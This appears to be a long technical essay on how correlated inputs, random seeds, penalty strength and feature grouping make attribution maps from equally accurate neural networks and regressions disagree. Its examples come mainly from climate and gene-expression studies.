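Krell and colleagues expected the average agreement with the truth to fall as correlation rose. With 1,000 maps it did not fall, and at first it increased. They suspect that stronger correlation smooths out noise in the maps and makes the task easier, since predictive performance also improved.

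The agreement became much less consistent. At Σ₀ the scores formed a fairly narrow bell curve around their average, but the curve widened as the correlation rose, with a sharp increase at Σ₅. The datasets from Σ₅ to Σ₈ produced more poor heatmaps than those from Σ₁ to Σ₄, even though the average heatmap was closer to the truth. The article plots these distributions but does not give their means or standard deviations in the text. The accompanying code release contains the tables.

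More data improved the average agreement and narrowed the spread. With a million maps, the heatmaps matched the truth almost perfectly at every correlation strength. SHAP and Input × Gradient gave very similar results throughout.

The result at a million maps is surprising if the matrices are as extreme as the formula implies. At Σ₈, the networks would have had to learn differences between cells that may account for only about 0.04% of the target's variance. For a linear function with a noisy target, the effective sample size in the zero-sum directions would shrink in proportion to the input variance in those directions, so a million maps at Σ₈ would be equivalent to about 360 with the observed correlations. The networks could probably learn such small differences because the synthetic target contains no noise.

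Climate scientists have far fewer than a million monthly maps, which would take about 83,000 years to collect. A century of observations provides 1,200, so the experiments with 1,000 maps are the most realistic in size. However, real targets are noisy, which would make the true attributions harder to recover.

An earlier version of the experiment, on the poster by Krell and colleagues, gave every pair of cells the same correlation and used three networks and 40 maps. The networks predicted poorly without correlation and accurately with very high correlation, but their heatmaps were inconsistent in both cases. The later experiment kept the ocean's spatial pattern in every matrix, so its networks always had some structure to learn from.

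Krell and colleagues also measured sparseness with the Gini index of the absolute attributions, which is high when a few cells receive most of the attribution. Sparseness fell as correlation rose, even with many training maps. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned more complex functions in which more cells contribute.

But sparseness can fall without any change in the network, so the fall is weak evidence about what the networks learned. In an ordinary map, some cells receive little attribution because their temperature is close to normal. This source of variation disappears in a nearly uniform map, where all cells have about the same anomaly. For a linear function with normally distributed weights, the Gini index of Input × Gradient is about 0.57 if the anomalies vary independently of the weights and 0.41 if all cells have the same anomaly.

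### Agreement among networks and agreement with the truth

For each map, Krell and colleagues plotted the average agreement among the ten networks' heatmaps against the heatmaps' average agreement with the truth. The points lay roughly on a line, so the heatmaps tended to be more accurate for maps on which the networks agreed more. The researchers suggest using disagreement among networks as a warning sign when the truth is unknown, but say this needs testing on other datasets and architectures.

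A simple model shows why the two kinds of agreement can rise together. Suppose each heatmap is the true map plus an error unrelated to it, and has correlation r with the true map. If different networks make independent errors, their heatmaps have correlation r² with each other. A correlation of 0.8 with the true map then gives a correlation of 0.64 between heatmaps, and 0.5 gives 0.25.

Shared errors raise the networks' agreement further. Krell and colleagues report similar distributions for agreement among networks and agreement with the truth. If both averaged 0.8, for example, the errors of different networks would need to correlate at about 0.44. This is plausible because all ten networks trained on the same maps.

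### Different networks or inaccurate explanations

To separate misdescription from real differences between the networks, Krell and colleagues used two metrics that compare a heatmap with its own network.

Faithfulness Correlation sets 50 random cells to zero, adds up their attributions and records how much the prediction changes. It repeats this 30 times, and the score is the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in prediction. Monotonicity Correlation changes one cell at a time, using five values within one standard deviation of the cell's mean. The score is the correlation between the size of each cell's attribution and the average change in the prediction.

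As correlation increased, both scores rose slightly and then stayed roughly level. SHAP's scores were lower and more variable than Input × Gradient's but followed a similar pattern. Krell and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the explanations changed little and that the networks had learned different functions.

These metrics also use unrealistic maps, such as a uniformly warm ocean with 50 scattered cells set to zero. We can still use the scores to check whether a heatmap describes how the network responds to separate changes in its inputs, which is what these methods are meant to show.

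Their other check used superpixels, blocks of neighbouring cells that SHAP treats as single features. They calculated each block's attribution directly and by adding up the SHAP values of its cells. The two results were nearly identical. Krell and colleagues argue that the results would have differed if correlated cells had made the SHAP values inaccurate.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with a zero baseline, SHAP replaces missing cells with zeros, so the correlations in the data don't enter the calculation. For an additive function, the exact Shapley value of a block equals the sum of its cells' Shapley values, however strongly the inputs are correlated.

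The two calculations also agree if the function contains products of two cells, because the Shapley rule divides each product equally between its cells or blocks. They can differ only if some terms combine three or more cells. If the function is x₁x₂x₃ and the first two cells form a block, adding up the cells' values gives that block two thirds of the effect, while the direct calculation gives it half. The near-identical results therefore suggest mainly that the networks had learned few such terms, as expected with an additive target. The fog-forecasting study *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* found explanations that were highly sensitive to the grouping.

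The comparison between sample sizes is more convincing. With a million maps, SHAP matched the truth almost perfectly even for strongly correlated inputs. If correlation by itself made SHAP inaccurate, these heatmaps should have been poor too. The smaller experiments used the same method and correlation strengths, so their heatmaps were probably poor mostly because the networks had learned other functions.

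It is less clear how many of those functions were near-equivalent. Krell and colleagues kept all ten networks in each setting without applying a tolerance, and their performance plot shows only each group's average R². With 1,000 maps, some networks may have fitted the target worse than others.

### Explaining blocks of cells

Krell and colleagues compared eight block sizes, from single cells to 8 × 8, using only four of the ten networks because SHAP takes a lot of computation. Agreement with the truth increased substantially from single cells to 2 × 2 blocks, and the gain tended to be larger for more strongly correlated datasets. Agreement among the networks followed a very similar pattern. Krell and colleagues infer that the networks differed mostly in how they distributed attribution within small neighbourhoods.

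The effect of moving weight between cells supports this interpretation. When a linear function's weight moves from one cell to another, the variance of the resulting change in output is proportional to 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two cells. If neighbouring cells have a correlation of 0.9 and distant cells have none, this variance is a tenth as large for neighbours as for distant cells. Mixing in a matrix of ones reduces both variances by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same at every step from Σ₀ to Σ₈.

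Summing cells also reduces errors unrelated to exchanges of attribution between neighbours. Suppose the cell-level heatmap has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, the four cells in each 2 × 2 block have the same true attribution, and their errors are independent. The correlation for blocks would then be 0.89. If the networks had only moved attribution around within each block, the correlation would be 1. An improvement from larger blocks is therefore consistent with exchanges between neighbours but does not prove them.

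The blocks in this experiment are also very large. Each 2 × 2 block covers 20 degrees of latitude and 22.5 degrees of longitude, or about 2,200 by 2,500 kilometres at the equator. The 8 × 8 blocks divide the map into at most 12 pieces, so a correlation across them is imprecise. On a finer grid, four neighbouring cells would cover a much smaller area and probably have more similar temperatures. Krell and colleagues propose repeating the experiment at several resolutions.

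### Other possible causes of the spread

Each correlation matrix had its own randomly generated target function, so Σ₄ and Σ₅ differ in function as well as correlation strength. Some functions may be harder to learn or explain than others. These differences probably do not explain the whole trend. If correlation had no effect and the nine functions differed only by chance, the probability of the four widest distributions falling on the last four matrices would be 1 in 126. But the position of the jump at Σ₅ could still depend on the function used there. Training on several functions per matrix, or on the same functions for every matrix, would separate the two effects.

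The functions may also have changed systematically. In the original benchmark, the slopes have the same spatial correlations as the temperatures. Krell and colleagues describe the new local functions only as random and do not state how their slopes were correlated. If the slopes' correlations matched each strengthened matrix, the true attributions at Σ₈ would be almost equal in every cell. The agreement score is unaffected by a heatmap's average level, so it would then depend entirely on tiny differences between cells.

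Training length is another possible cause. With a fixed batch size and number of passes through the data, a million maps provide 1,000 times as many training steps as 1,000 maps. The article doesn't state the batch size or the number of passes. For a linear function, errors in the zero-sum directions take about 17 times as many steps to shrink at Σ₅ as with the observed correlations, and about 2,800 times as many at Σ₈. Part of the benefit attributed to more data could therefore come from longer training. Training the networks with 1,000 maps for as many steps as the networks with a million maps would test this.

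Each plot of agreement with the truth pools 1,000 values, from 100 maps and 10 networks. The width of the distribution therefore reflects differences between maps as well as between networks, and doesn't directly measure how much retraining changes an explanation. If all ten networks scored 0.9 on half of the maps and 0.5 on the other half, the distribution would be wide even though changing the seed had no effect on the scores.

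The average correlation between two networks' heatmaps for the same map better measures the effect of retraining. Krell and colleagues report that the mean correlation among attributions did not decrease with 1,000 maps, which suggests that typical pairs of networks agreed about as well when inputs were highly correlated as when they were weakly correlated. The clearest finding is therefore that agreement became less consistent and more heatmaps were far from the truth. Calculating the spread across the ten networks for each map, then averaging over maps, would measure the effect of the seed.

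At the strongest correlations, the 100 maps also differ almost only in average ocean temperature. Two equally warm maps therefore have nearly the same true attributions, so the maps are far from 100 independent tests. A network that has learned the wrong slopes for warm anomalies may get all of the warm maps wrong. This could widen the pooled distribution even if the typical error stayed the same.

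Krell and colleagues say that their results may depend on the additive target and the fully connected architecture. An additive target makes the true attributions unambiguous, but in the real climate the effect of one ocean region may depend on the temperature of another. Explanation methods can then divide the joint effect between the regions differently even for the same network, a source of disagreement that the benchmark excludes.

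A fully connected network has separate first-layer weights for each cell, so it can easily move weight between neighbouring cells. A convolutional network shares its weights across cells, which may restrict this. But Krell and colleagues expect explanations of single cells to be harder for convolutional networks, because these networks combine cells into larger patterns.

Even the smallest training sets had 900 maps after the validation split, more than the 460 input cells. The first layer therefore had no frozen directions, which are directions in which training can never change the initial weights. Many climate studies have more cells than samples, so their solutions may depend more on the random seed. The experiment also strengthened all correlations together, so it doesn't show what happens when two particular distant regions become strongly correlated, as the Pacific and Indian Oceans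 might. Krell and colleagues suggest testing this.

### Which function defines the truth

The benchmark's true attributions describe the function that generated the data. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, object that a trained network computes a different function, so these attributions only approximate the correct explanation of the network. A method that explains the network perfectly could therefore score poorly.

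The objection matters because Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset*, describe the known attributions as a way to assess the faithfulness of any explanation method. Their article is more cautious, saying that the comparison is fair only if the network closely approximates the generating function, and that some discrepancy will always remain. Its evidence for a close approximation is the R² of 0.99, but the toy example with four perfect functions shows that a high R² does not guarantee similar attributions.

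Bommer and colleagues instead use metrics that don't require a known generating function. They trained networks to predict which decade a temperature map came from and compared explanation methods on five properties, including faithfulness and robustness to small changes in the input. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient did well on both of these. Such metrics can help someone choose a method for a particular network, but they can't establish whether the network relies on the true drivers.

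Krell and colleagues do not cite this objection, but their design largely avoids it. They set out to break the assumption that an accurate network must have learned the generating function. The difference between a heatmap and the true attributions is therefore part of what they want to measure, and they use the faithfulness metrics to judge how much of that difference comes from the explanation method. The generating function is also the right standard for a scientist looking for true drivers.

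One could test the explanation methods alone by setting a network's weights by hand instead of training it. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the piecewise-linear target exactly with six hidden units per cell, or 2,748 units for the original 458 cells. The true attributions would then be the same for the network and the generating function, so any error in a heatmap would come from the explanation method.

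## Retraining to measure how far explanations vary

Outside synthetic tests, nobody knows the true attributions. But anyone with enough computing time can train a network again and see whether its explanation changes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside held-out data and choose a tolerance.
2. Train a set of networks that differ only in the random choices under study.
3. Drop every network whose held-out loss exceeds the best one's by more than the tolerance.
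4. Explain the same inputs for all remaining networks, with the same method and settings.
5. Compare the resulting maps pair by pair.

### What to vary between runs

Varying the initial weights, sample order and dropout together measures how much explanations would differ if a user retrained the network, and varying one at a time shows where the differences come from.

Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on each of five classification datasets. The networks in a pool differed only in their initial weights, only in sample order, only in dropout, or in all three. They repeated this at four batch sizes, for a total of 8,000 networks. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers for the three tabular datasets (spoken letters, small images of digits and simulated waveforms) and a convolutional network for the two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

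On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the agreement between explanations more than changing the sample order or dropout did, and about as much as changing everything at once. The differences were weaker on images, but this could be due to either the data or the architecture, because the two kinds of network were never trained on the same dataset. The runs with only a new sample order or new dropout all started from the same initial weights, so their spread might be larger or smaller from a different starting point.

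Retraining with new random seeds leaves the training data unchanged, so the spread across seeds does not include sampling error. Resampling the training data while keeping the held-out data fixed can include it, for example by drawing with replacement a sample the size of the original training set. For a climate record, resampling whole years or longer blocks is better than resampling single months, because neighbouring months are not independent. A study should report the spread across seeds separately from the spread across resamples.

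### Which networks to keep

A sensible tolerance is about as large as the smallest difference that the held-out data can detect. To find it, one can compute the difference between two networks' losses on each of the m held-out samples. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, their mean has a standard error of s/√m. In classification, if exactly one of the two networks is right on a share q of the samples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(q/m). With q = 10% and 1,000 samples, this standard error is one percentage point.

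A much smaller tolerance discards networks that did slightly worse only by luck. Apicella and colleagues tried ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. Their test set for spoken letters has about 1,560 samples, so the smallest tolerance keeps only networks that make at most one more error than the best. A very wide tolerance admits networks that fit poorly, and their explanations may differ for that reason alone. The comparison is therefore worth repeating at half and at twice the chosen tolerance. The data used for this step should not also be used to decide when training stops.

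### How many networks to train

Comparing 10 networks gives 45 pairs and comparing 100 gives 4,950, but pairs that share a network are not independent, so precision depends mainly on the number of networks. Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools to measure how precisely they could estimate the share of networks within the tolerance. The typical standard deviation of that share was 9.7 percentage points with 10 networks, 4.6 with 50 and 3.2 with 100. They don't claim that 100 networks are enough for other problems, and the precision of the average agreement between explanations may differ.

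Finding a rare solution takes more runs than estimating an average. If a share p of all runs reaches a solution, N runs will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a solution that one run in ten reaches, ten runs will all miss it about 35% of the time, and 30 runs will all miss it about 4% of the time. Even if ten networks all agree, up to about a quarter of further runs could reach a different solution (at 95% confidence). Ten networks are often enough to reveal a large spread, but their agreement is weak evidence that the spread is small.

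### How to compare the maps

Every network should explain the same inputs, with the same baseline or background data. Apicella and colleagues also compared only pairs of networks that predicted the same class for an input, to avoid comparing explanations of different predictions.

The measure of similarity should match the claim that someone wants to make from the map.

| Measure | Suits a claim about | Can mislead because |
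|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation across features | the overall pattern | a few large attributions dominate it |
| Top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-ranked features that two maps have in common | which features matter most | features with nearly equal attributions can swap places at the cut-off |
| Sign agreement | the direction of each effect | negligible attributions count as much as large ones |

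These measures can give different results for the same pair of maps. For example, the attributions (3, 2.9, 0.1, −0.1) and (2.9, 3, −0.1, 0.1) have a correlation of 0.99 and the same top two features, but their top features differ and only half of their signs match. Sign agreement is more useful when it leaves out features whose attributions are close to zero in both maps.

Top-k overlap should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random rankings of d features share k/d of their top k on average, so an overlap of 30% among the top 10% is three times what chance would give. For the top 10%, the expected overlap of random rankings is about 10% however many features there are, and having more features only makes the overlap less variable. This counts against Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because its top 10% contains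 about 307 values, compared with a handful on tabular data.

On a gridded map, all three measures count a shift of attribution to a neighbouring cell as disagreement. Summing the attributions within blocks before comparing them, as Krell and colleagues did, avoids this if the claim is only about regions.

### Why more near-equivalent networks can agree better

In Apicella and colleagues' pools, the number of networks within the tolerance was a poor indicator of how much those networks disagreed. On tabular data, new initial weights generally left the fewest networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed the most in both predictions and explanations. New sample orders and new dropout left more networks within the tolerance, and these agreed more closely.

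The numbers differ because accuracy varied more with new initial weights than with new dropout. For spoken letters and batches of 64, average accuracy was 86.3% in both cases, but the standard deviation was 1.7 percentage points with new initial weights and 0.8 with new dropout. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the accuracies are roughly normal, keeping only networks within 3 points of the best therefore leaves about 23 of the 100 with new initial weights and about 89 of the 100 with new dropout. The count measures how similar the networks' accuracies are. Networks that start from the same weights tend to have similar accuracies and to learn similar functions.

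This qualifies the claim that more solutions mean more varied explanations, because the number of trained networks that pass a threshold can rise while their explanations become more alike. It does not refute the claim as Krell and colleagues make it, because the study did not compare a small set of near-equivalent functions with a large one or vary the correlation between inputs. For a given dataset, all four kinds of pool used the same data and architecture, so they sampled practically the same set of functions in different ways.

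Raising the tolerance enlarges the set of functions, but on the image datasets it hardly changed the overlap between explanations. For a linear function, a tolerance 30 times as large makes the ellipsoid of solutions about 5.5 times as wide. The accuracies of the image networks, however, typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so a tolerance of 1.5 points already includes nearly all 100 networks. Raising it further enlarges the set in theory without adding trained networks to the comparison. The stable overlap may only mean that training reaches a small part of the set.

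### Separating the explainer's noise from differences between networks

Some explanation methods use random sampling, so they can give different explanations for the same network. SHAP, for example, often fills in missing features from a random sample of K background rows. For a linear function of standardised inputs, the interventional SHAP value depends on the feature's mean, and estimating that mean from K rows gives a standard error of 1/√K. With 100 rows, each attribution has a random error of about 10% of the feature's weight. Correlated inputs allow large opposing weights, which increase these errors. With weights of (2, −1), the errors are 0.2 and 0.1, compared with 0.1 and 0 for weights of (1, 0).

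Running the explainer repeatedly on one fixed network, with a new explainer seed each time, measures the explainer's noise, which can then be compared with the variation across networks. If every network also gets its own explainer seed, the measured variance across networks is the sum of the explainer's variance and the variance due to the networks themselves. For example, if an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.25 across networks and 0.15 across repeats on one network, the networks themselves account for a standard deviation of √(0.25² − 0.15²) = 0.20.

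A similar correction works for correlations between maps. If repeated maps of one network correlate at 0.8 and maps of different networks correlate at 0.6, the noise-free correlation between networks is about 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This assumes that the noise is independent of the maps and about equally large for all networks, so it is worth repeating the explainer on several networks. Gradient and Input × Gradient don't need the correction because they involve no sampling.

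Giving all networks the same background rows removes much of the noise from the comparison. But every map then contains errors from that one sample, and comparing the networks cannot reveal them.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, applied this kind of test to four tabular datasets and five types of model, including two kinds of neural network. They either kept the trained model and drew a new background of 100 rows, or kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model with a new seed, with five runs of each. On the two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On the two larger ones, with about 45,000 records each, redrawing the background changed them more. Hwang and colleagues point out that models vary more when training data are scarce. The background sample, by contrast, had 100 rows for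 every dataset.

The choice of measure affected the results here too. Hwang and colleagues counted how many pairs of runs differed by more than a reference value, which they derived from random attributions or randomly perturbed rankings. Almost no pair exceeded this value when they measured the straight-line distance between attribution vectors. But when they measured the overlap of the top three features, between 10% and 65% of pairs exceeded it on the larger of two credit datasets, depending on the model and on which of three sampling methods chose the background rows. For one neural network trained on that dataset, two SHAP runs with randomly drawn background rows gave different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. A small amount of noise is enough to reorder features with similar attributions.

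They could not control all the random sampling inside SHAP, so the noise they measured does not come only from the background rows. The size of the effect also depends on the available computing time, because a larger background sample gives a more precise explanation but takes longer to compute. Five runs for one of their settings took about five days on one graphics processor.

In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) used students' clicks in online courses to predict whether they would pass. The explanation method searched for the smallest change in a student's behaviour that would change the prediction. Swamy reports that a difference in random initial weights could lead to vastly different explanations, even when the data, architecture and computing environment were the same.

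Swamy also interviewed experts in learning science about two equally accurate models with different explanations. Three of the 15 participants could not imagine that two models with the same architecture would make the same prediction for different reasons. Their trust in the models fell as the explanations diverged, while their trust in two human teaching assistants who disagreed in the same way changed little.

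Also training the networks on inputs slightly altered to mislead them made the explanations more consistent without reducing accuracy. The networks also relied on fewer features. This may be because such training acts like the Lasso. In a linear function, shifting every input by up to e can change the prediction by as much as e·Σ|wⱼ|, so training on the most harmful shifts penalises the sum of absolute weights. It may therefore favour the same correlated feature in every run, whether or not that feature actually drives the outcome.

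### When correlation changes the SHAP values of a fixed function

SHAP values also depend on the distribution of the inputs, so they can change even when the network stays the same and the explainer has no sampling noise. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP in terms of conditional expectations, the average output given the features already known. When inputs are correlated, knowing one feature changes the expected values of the others.

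Take f = x₁, with two Gaussian inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Conditional SHAP considers both orders in which the features can become known:

- If x₁ comes first, the expected output rises from 0 to x₁. Adding x₂ then changes nothing.
- If x₂ comes first, the expected output changes from 0 to ρx₂. Adding x₁ then changes it by x₁ − ρx₂.

Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ − ρx₂/2 for x₁ and ρx₂/2 for x₂. The credit that x₂ receives therefore depends on ρ.

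Interventional SHAP does not have this problem with a linear function, but for f = x₁x₂ its values also depend on the correlation. The average output is ρ before any feature is known and 0 once either feature alone is known. When both are known, the output is x₁x₂, so each feature receives (x₁x₂ − ρ)/2. The table gives both results at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Correlation ρ | Conditional SHAP for f = x₁ | Interventional SHAP for f = x₁x₂ |
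|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 0.9 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| 0.99 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.005, 0.005) |

If the background data change from network to network, for instance because the training data are resampled, some of the variation between maps may come from the background. Using the same background for all networks prevents this. Comparing explanations for two periods or regions calls for the same caution, since the correlation between inputs may differ even if the network treats both periods or regions the same way.

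Compressing the background data can also change the result. Hwang and colleagues tested a common shortcut that replaces the background data with the centres of 100 clusters. Explanations varied much less from run to run, but on the larger credit dataset, between 78% and 90% of them differed from the explanation based on the full training data by more than the reference value for the top three features.

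### Gene panels from equally accurate models

Cancer researchers often report the genes that a model weights most heavily as candidates for further study. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) examined how this list depends on the training settings. Using data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, Bensmail trained logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Each combination of 100 strengths of a squared penalty and 100 splits of the data produced one model, for a total of 10,000.

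The models were about 98.4% accurate on held-out patients. Models with a strong penalty were on average 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those with a weak one, well within the tolerance of one point. But the two groups ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits with a strong penalty and in none with a weak one. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits with a strong penalty and in 87 with a weak one.

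Retraining with new seeds could not have revealed this, because this kind of regression has exactly one best solution for given data and a given penalty. Even 100 fully trained runs would all select the same genes. The penalty strength determines which solution that is, and researchers usually choose the strength to improve predictions.

Correlation between genes probably contributes to the effect. In a linear regression with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, a squared penalty shrinks all weights by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. With correlated inputs, it shrinks the weights most along the flat directions, which can change the order. This argument holds only approximately for logistic regression, and chance correlations in a limited sample can have the same effect as real ones. Bensmail varied the penalty but not the correlation, and so did not measure how large this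 contribution is.

Strong penalties also made the lists more reproducible. Of the 50 leading genes, 45 recurred in at least 70% of the splits when the penalty was strongest, compared with 30 when it was weak. This is expected from the ridge calculation, because the penalty suppresses the directions that the data determine poorly. For the same reason, the greater reproducibility is weak evidence about which genes are the true drivers. Bensmail found independent evidence from protein measurements for several of the genes that strong penalties favour, including HMGCS2, but this shows only that they are markers of tumours.

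The study then simulated researchers who try ten penalty strengths, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. In one comparison, the centres of the two penalty ranges differed by a factor of 1,000. After the study removed the 25 genes that both kinds of model reliably rank highly, the top ten candidates from the two ranges shared only 2.4 genes on average. The mean accuracies differed by 0.06 percentage points, so a researcher looking at accuracy would have no reason to suspect that another range would have produced a different list.

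Bensmail used both SHAP and LIME, which helps show how much noise the explainer adds. Two models from the same penalty group shared 93% to 95% of their top 50 genes under SHAP, which is deterministic for these models, but only 62% to 78% under LIME, which samples at random. Random sampling is probably not the only reason for the difference, since LIME explained the predicted probability, while SHAP explained the score the model uses to compute that probability.

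Resampling the data produced much larger differences in another test. Bensmail reconstructed a published procedure for finding biomarkers and repeated it on 20 resamples of its patients. The model that best matched the averaged list of 50 genes had only 23 of them in its own top 50, and no gene in the list was in the top 50 of all 20 models. The explanations still differed when all the models were explained on the same patients, so the models themselves differed.

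A deep network trained on the tumour data with different seeds showed another pattern. The explanations from most runs agreed, but a minority pointed in the opposite direction. Averaging over the runs could hide this minority, and a measure that ignores signs would miss it completely.

### Searching for solutions that new seeds miss

Retraining with new seeds reveals only the solutions that a training procedure tends to reach. If every run relies on the simplest cue, or if the problem has a single best solution, the runs will agree even though other functions fit the data almost as well. Finding those functions requires a deliberate search.

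Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed computing the smallest and largest reliance on a feature among all near-equivalent functions, a range they call model class reliance. In the earlier example where y = x₁ and ρ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.02 allows a reliance on x₁ from about 0 to about 8, while fully trained runs would all give a value near 2.

Dong and Rudin's variable importance clouds record how much each function relies on every feature, so they show which combinations of reliance are possible. Separate ranges for each feature lose this information. For example, a function with almost no reliance on x₁ must rely heavily on x₂, so the lower limits of the two ranges can't occur together.

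Computing the exact range is usually impractical for neural networks, but one can do a simple version of the search by removing a feature or region from the inputs and retraining. If the new network's loss stays within the tolerance, a near-equivalent solution exists that does not use that feature or region. For the NAO, one could train a network without the tropical Pacific to see whether the other oceans can replace it. A large drop in skill is harder to interpret, because the Pacific may contain information that is not available elsewhere, or the new network may have trained badly.

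Other methods search for different solutions without specifying a feature in advance. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini et al., 2022) trains networks to agree on the labelled training data but disagree on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. This can separate x₁ from x₂ only if the two differ in some of the unlabelled inputs. If they are as strongly correlated there as in the training data, a network that relies on x₁ will disagree little with one that relies on x₂.

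Teney and colleagues, in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022), train several networks together and penalise similarity between their input gradients. A small calculation shows how such a penalty uses the correlation. Let the first function be x₁, with gradient (1, 0), and train a second linear function on the same target. Add a penalty of 0.1 times the squared dot product of the two gradients, which here is 0.1w₁². The best weights for the second function are then

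w₁ = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + 0.1) and w₂ = ρ(1 − w₁)

At ρ = 0.99, this gives weights of (0.17, 0.83) and an R² of 0.986, so the second function has moved most of its weight to x₂ with little loss of fit. With uncorrelated inputs, the same penalty gives (0.91, 0), because nothing can replace x₁. The penalty therefore shows which features can substitute for each other. As with ordinary retraining, one has to check each network's loss without the penalty and drop any network whose loss is outside the tolerance.

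A search of this kind can prove that a different solution exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none. The spread it finds is a lower limit and depends on which differences the method rewards. The search also doesn't show how often normal training would reach the new solutions, so networks from a search should not be pooled with those from ordinary runs to estimate how much retraining changes an explanation.

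Newer methods cover the set of solutions more systematically, at least for some kinds of model. Bensmail describes a method by Donnelly and colleagues (2023) that estimates how a feature's importance varies across both near-equivalent models and resampled data, which gives more stable results than using a single model. Apicella and colleagues cite work from 2026 by Arslan and colleagues that lists near-equivalent sparse decision trees in order of score. These trees can be listed because they use yes-or-no features and there are a finite number of them. A neural network's weights vary continuously, so Apicella and colleagues regard computing the exact set for networks as generally intractable.

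## Choosing what to claim about the world

A researcher can still report a result when near-equivalent networks have different explanations, but each option has a drawback. Grouping correlated inputs loses detail about the individual inputs. An average over networks doesn't describe any single network, and reporting only what all of them share leaves some comparisons unresolved. A claim about the data-generating function can keep the detail, but it needs evidence from outside the networks.

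### Why totals vary less than their parts

For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the least-squares weights have the covariance matrix σ²Σ⁻¹/n. A combination c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ therefore has variance (σ²/n) · cᵀΣ⁻¹c. The matrix Σ⁻¹ has 1/(1 − ρ²) on its diagonal and −ρ/(1 − ρ²) elsewhere, so the factor cᵀΣ⁻¹c is

(2 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ²) = 2/(1 + ρ) for the sum w₁ + w₂, and

(2 + 2ρ)/(1 − ρ²) = 2/(1 − ρ) for the difference w₁ − w₂.

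At ρ = 0.99 these are 1.005 and 200. With ten features that all correlate at 0.99, the factor is 1.009 for the total and 90 for any single weight.

The same factor limits how much near-equivalent solutions can differ, because a combination of weights can move by at most √(ε · cᵀΣ⁻¹c) from its best value. When y = x₁ and the tolerance ε is 0.02, the sum of the two weights must lie between 0.86 and 1.14, but their difference, whose true value is 1, can range from −1 to 3. This is why Krell and colleagues' networks agreed better on superpixels than on single cells.

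The total has to be a sum of signed attributions, not of their absolute values. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the functions 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ both have a total attribution of 1, but the absolute values add up to 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Adding attributions is also safer than adding weights. If two regions have a correlation of −0.99, the sum of their weights is uncertain, but the sum of their attributions in a typical year is still stable.

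In an unusual year, a group's total attribution can be as uncertain as the attributions of its individual features. The variance of the total at an input x is proportional to xᵀΣ⁻¹x. At ρ = 0.99, this expression equals 1.005 if both features are one standard deviation above normal, 50 if only one of them is, and 200 if they deviate in opposite directions. Grouping the Pacific and the Indian Ocean therefore helps least in years when only one of them is warm.

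### When the choice of groups reverses the result

*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* shows how much an explanation can depend on how the inputs are grouped. The study explains FogNet, whose input is 384 maps of 32 × 32 cells, in five physical groups such as wind or the vertical profile of temperature and humidity. The researchers shuffled small blocks within a map, then whole maps, then whole groups, and recorded the loss of skill each time. They also added up the scores of the blocks and maps in each group.

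By these sums, the group containing surface moisture, visibility and vertical air motion was the most important, but it ranked last when the researchers shuffled each group as a whole. The temperature and humidity profile went from having almost no importance to being important, much as the atmospheric profile did on the poster by Krell, Kamangir and colleagues. That makes physical sense, because fog depends on how temperature changes with height, which cannot be determined from a single level.

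A small calculation shows how such a reversal can happen. Let the target be the average of 100 identical cells plus 0.5z, where z is an independent feature and everything has variance 1. For a function that fits perfectly, shuffling a feature raises the squared error by twice the square of its weight. Each cell has a weight of 0.01 and scores 0.0002, so the 100 scores add up to 0.02, far below the 0.5 for z. Shuffling the cells together gives 2, four times the score of z. The loss grows with the square of the disturbance, so scores based on it can't be added to get a group's score, although the signed SHAP values of a linear function can.

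The researchers conclude that each way of grouping the inputs measures something different, and that comparing several groupings shows the scale of the patterns a network uses. They explained a single trained network, so the reversal comes from the choice of grouping and not from retraining. Their evidence about scale is incomplete, because shuffling, a SHAP variant and retraining without each group ranked the five groups differently. Retraining made the groups look about equally important, which suggests that a new network can partly make up for a missing group by using the others.

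Summing the scores also helped here, because it averaged out much of the explainer's noise. In three repetitions of the block-level shuffling, each taking 80 hours, the block maps had little in common, but the ranking of the summed scores was fairly consistent.

### Grouping distant regions

Rectangular blocks can only group neighbouring cells. The fog study mentions teleconnections (links between the weather of distant regions) but does not test groups that contain them. It argues that grouping by the correlation matrix suits tables, where features such as height and weight are related throughout the dataset, but not the moving patterns in images. Climate maps fall between the two. A cell always represents the same place, so its correlation with a distant cell is meaningful, but that correlation can change with the season.

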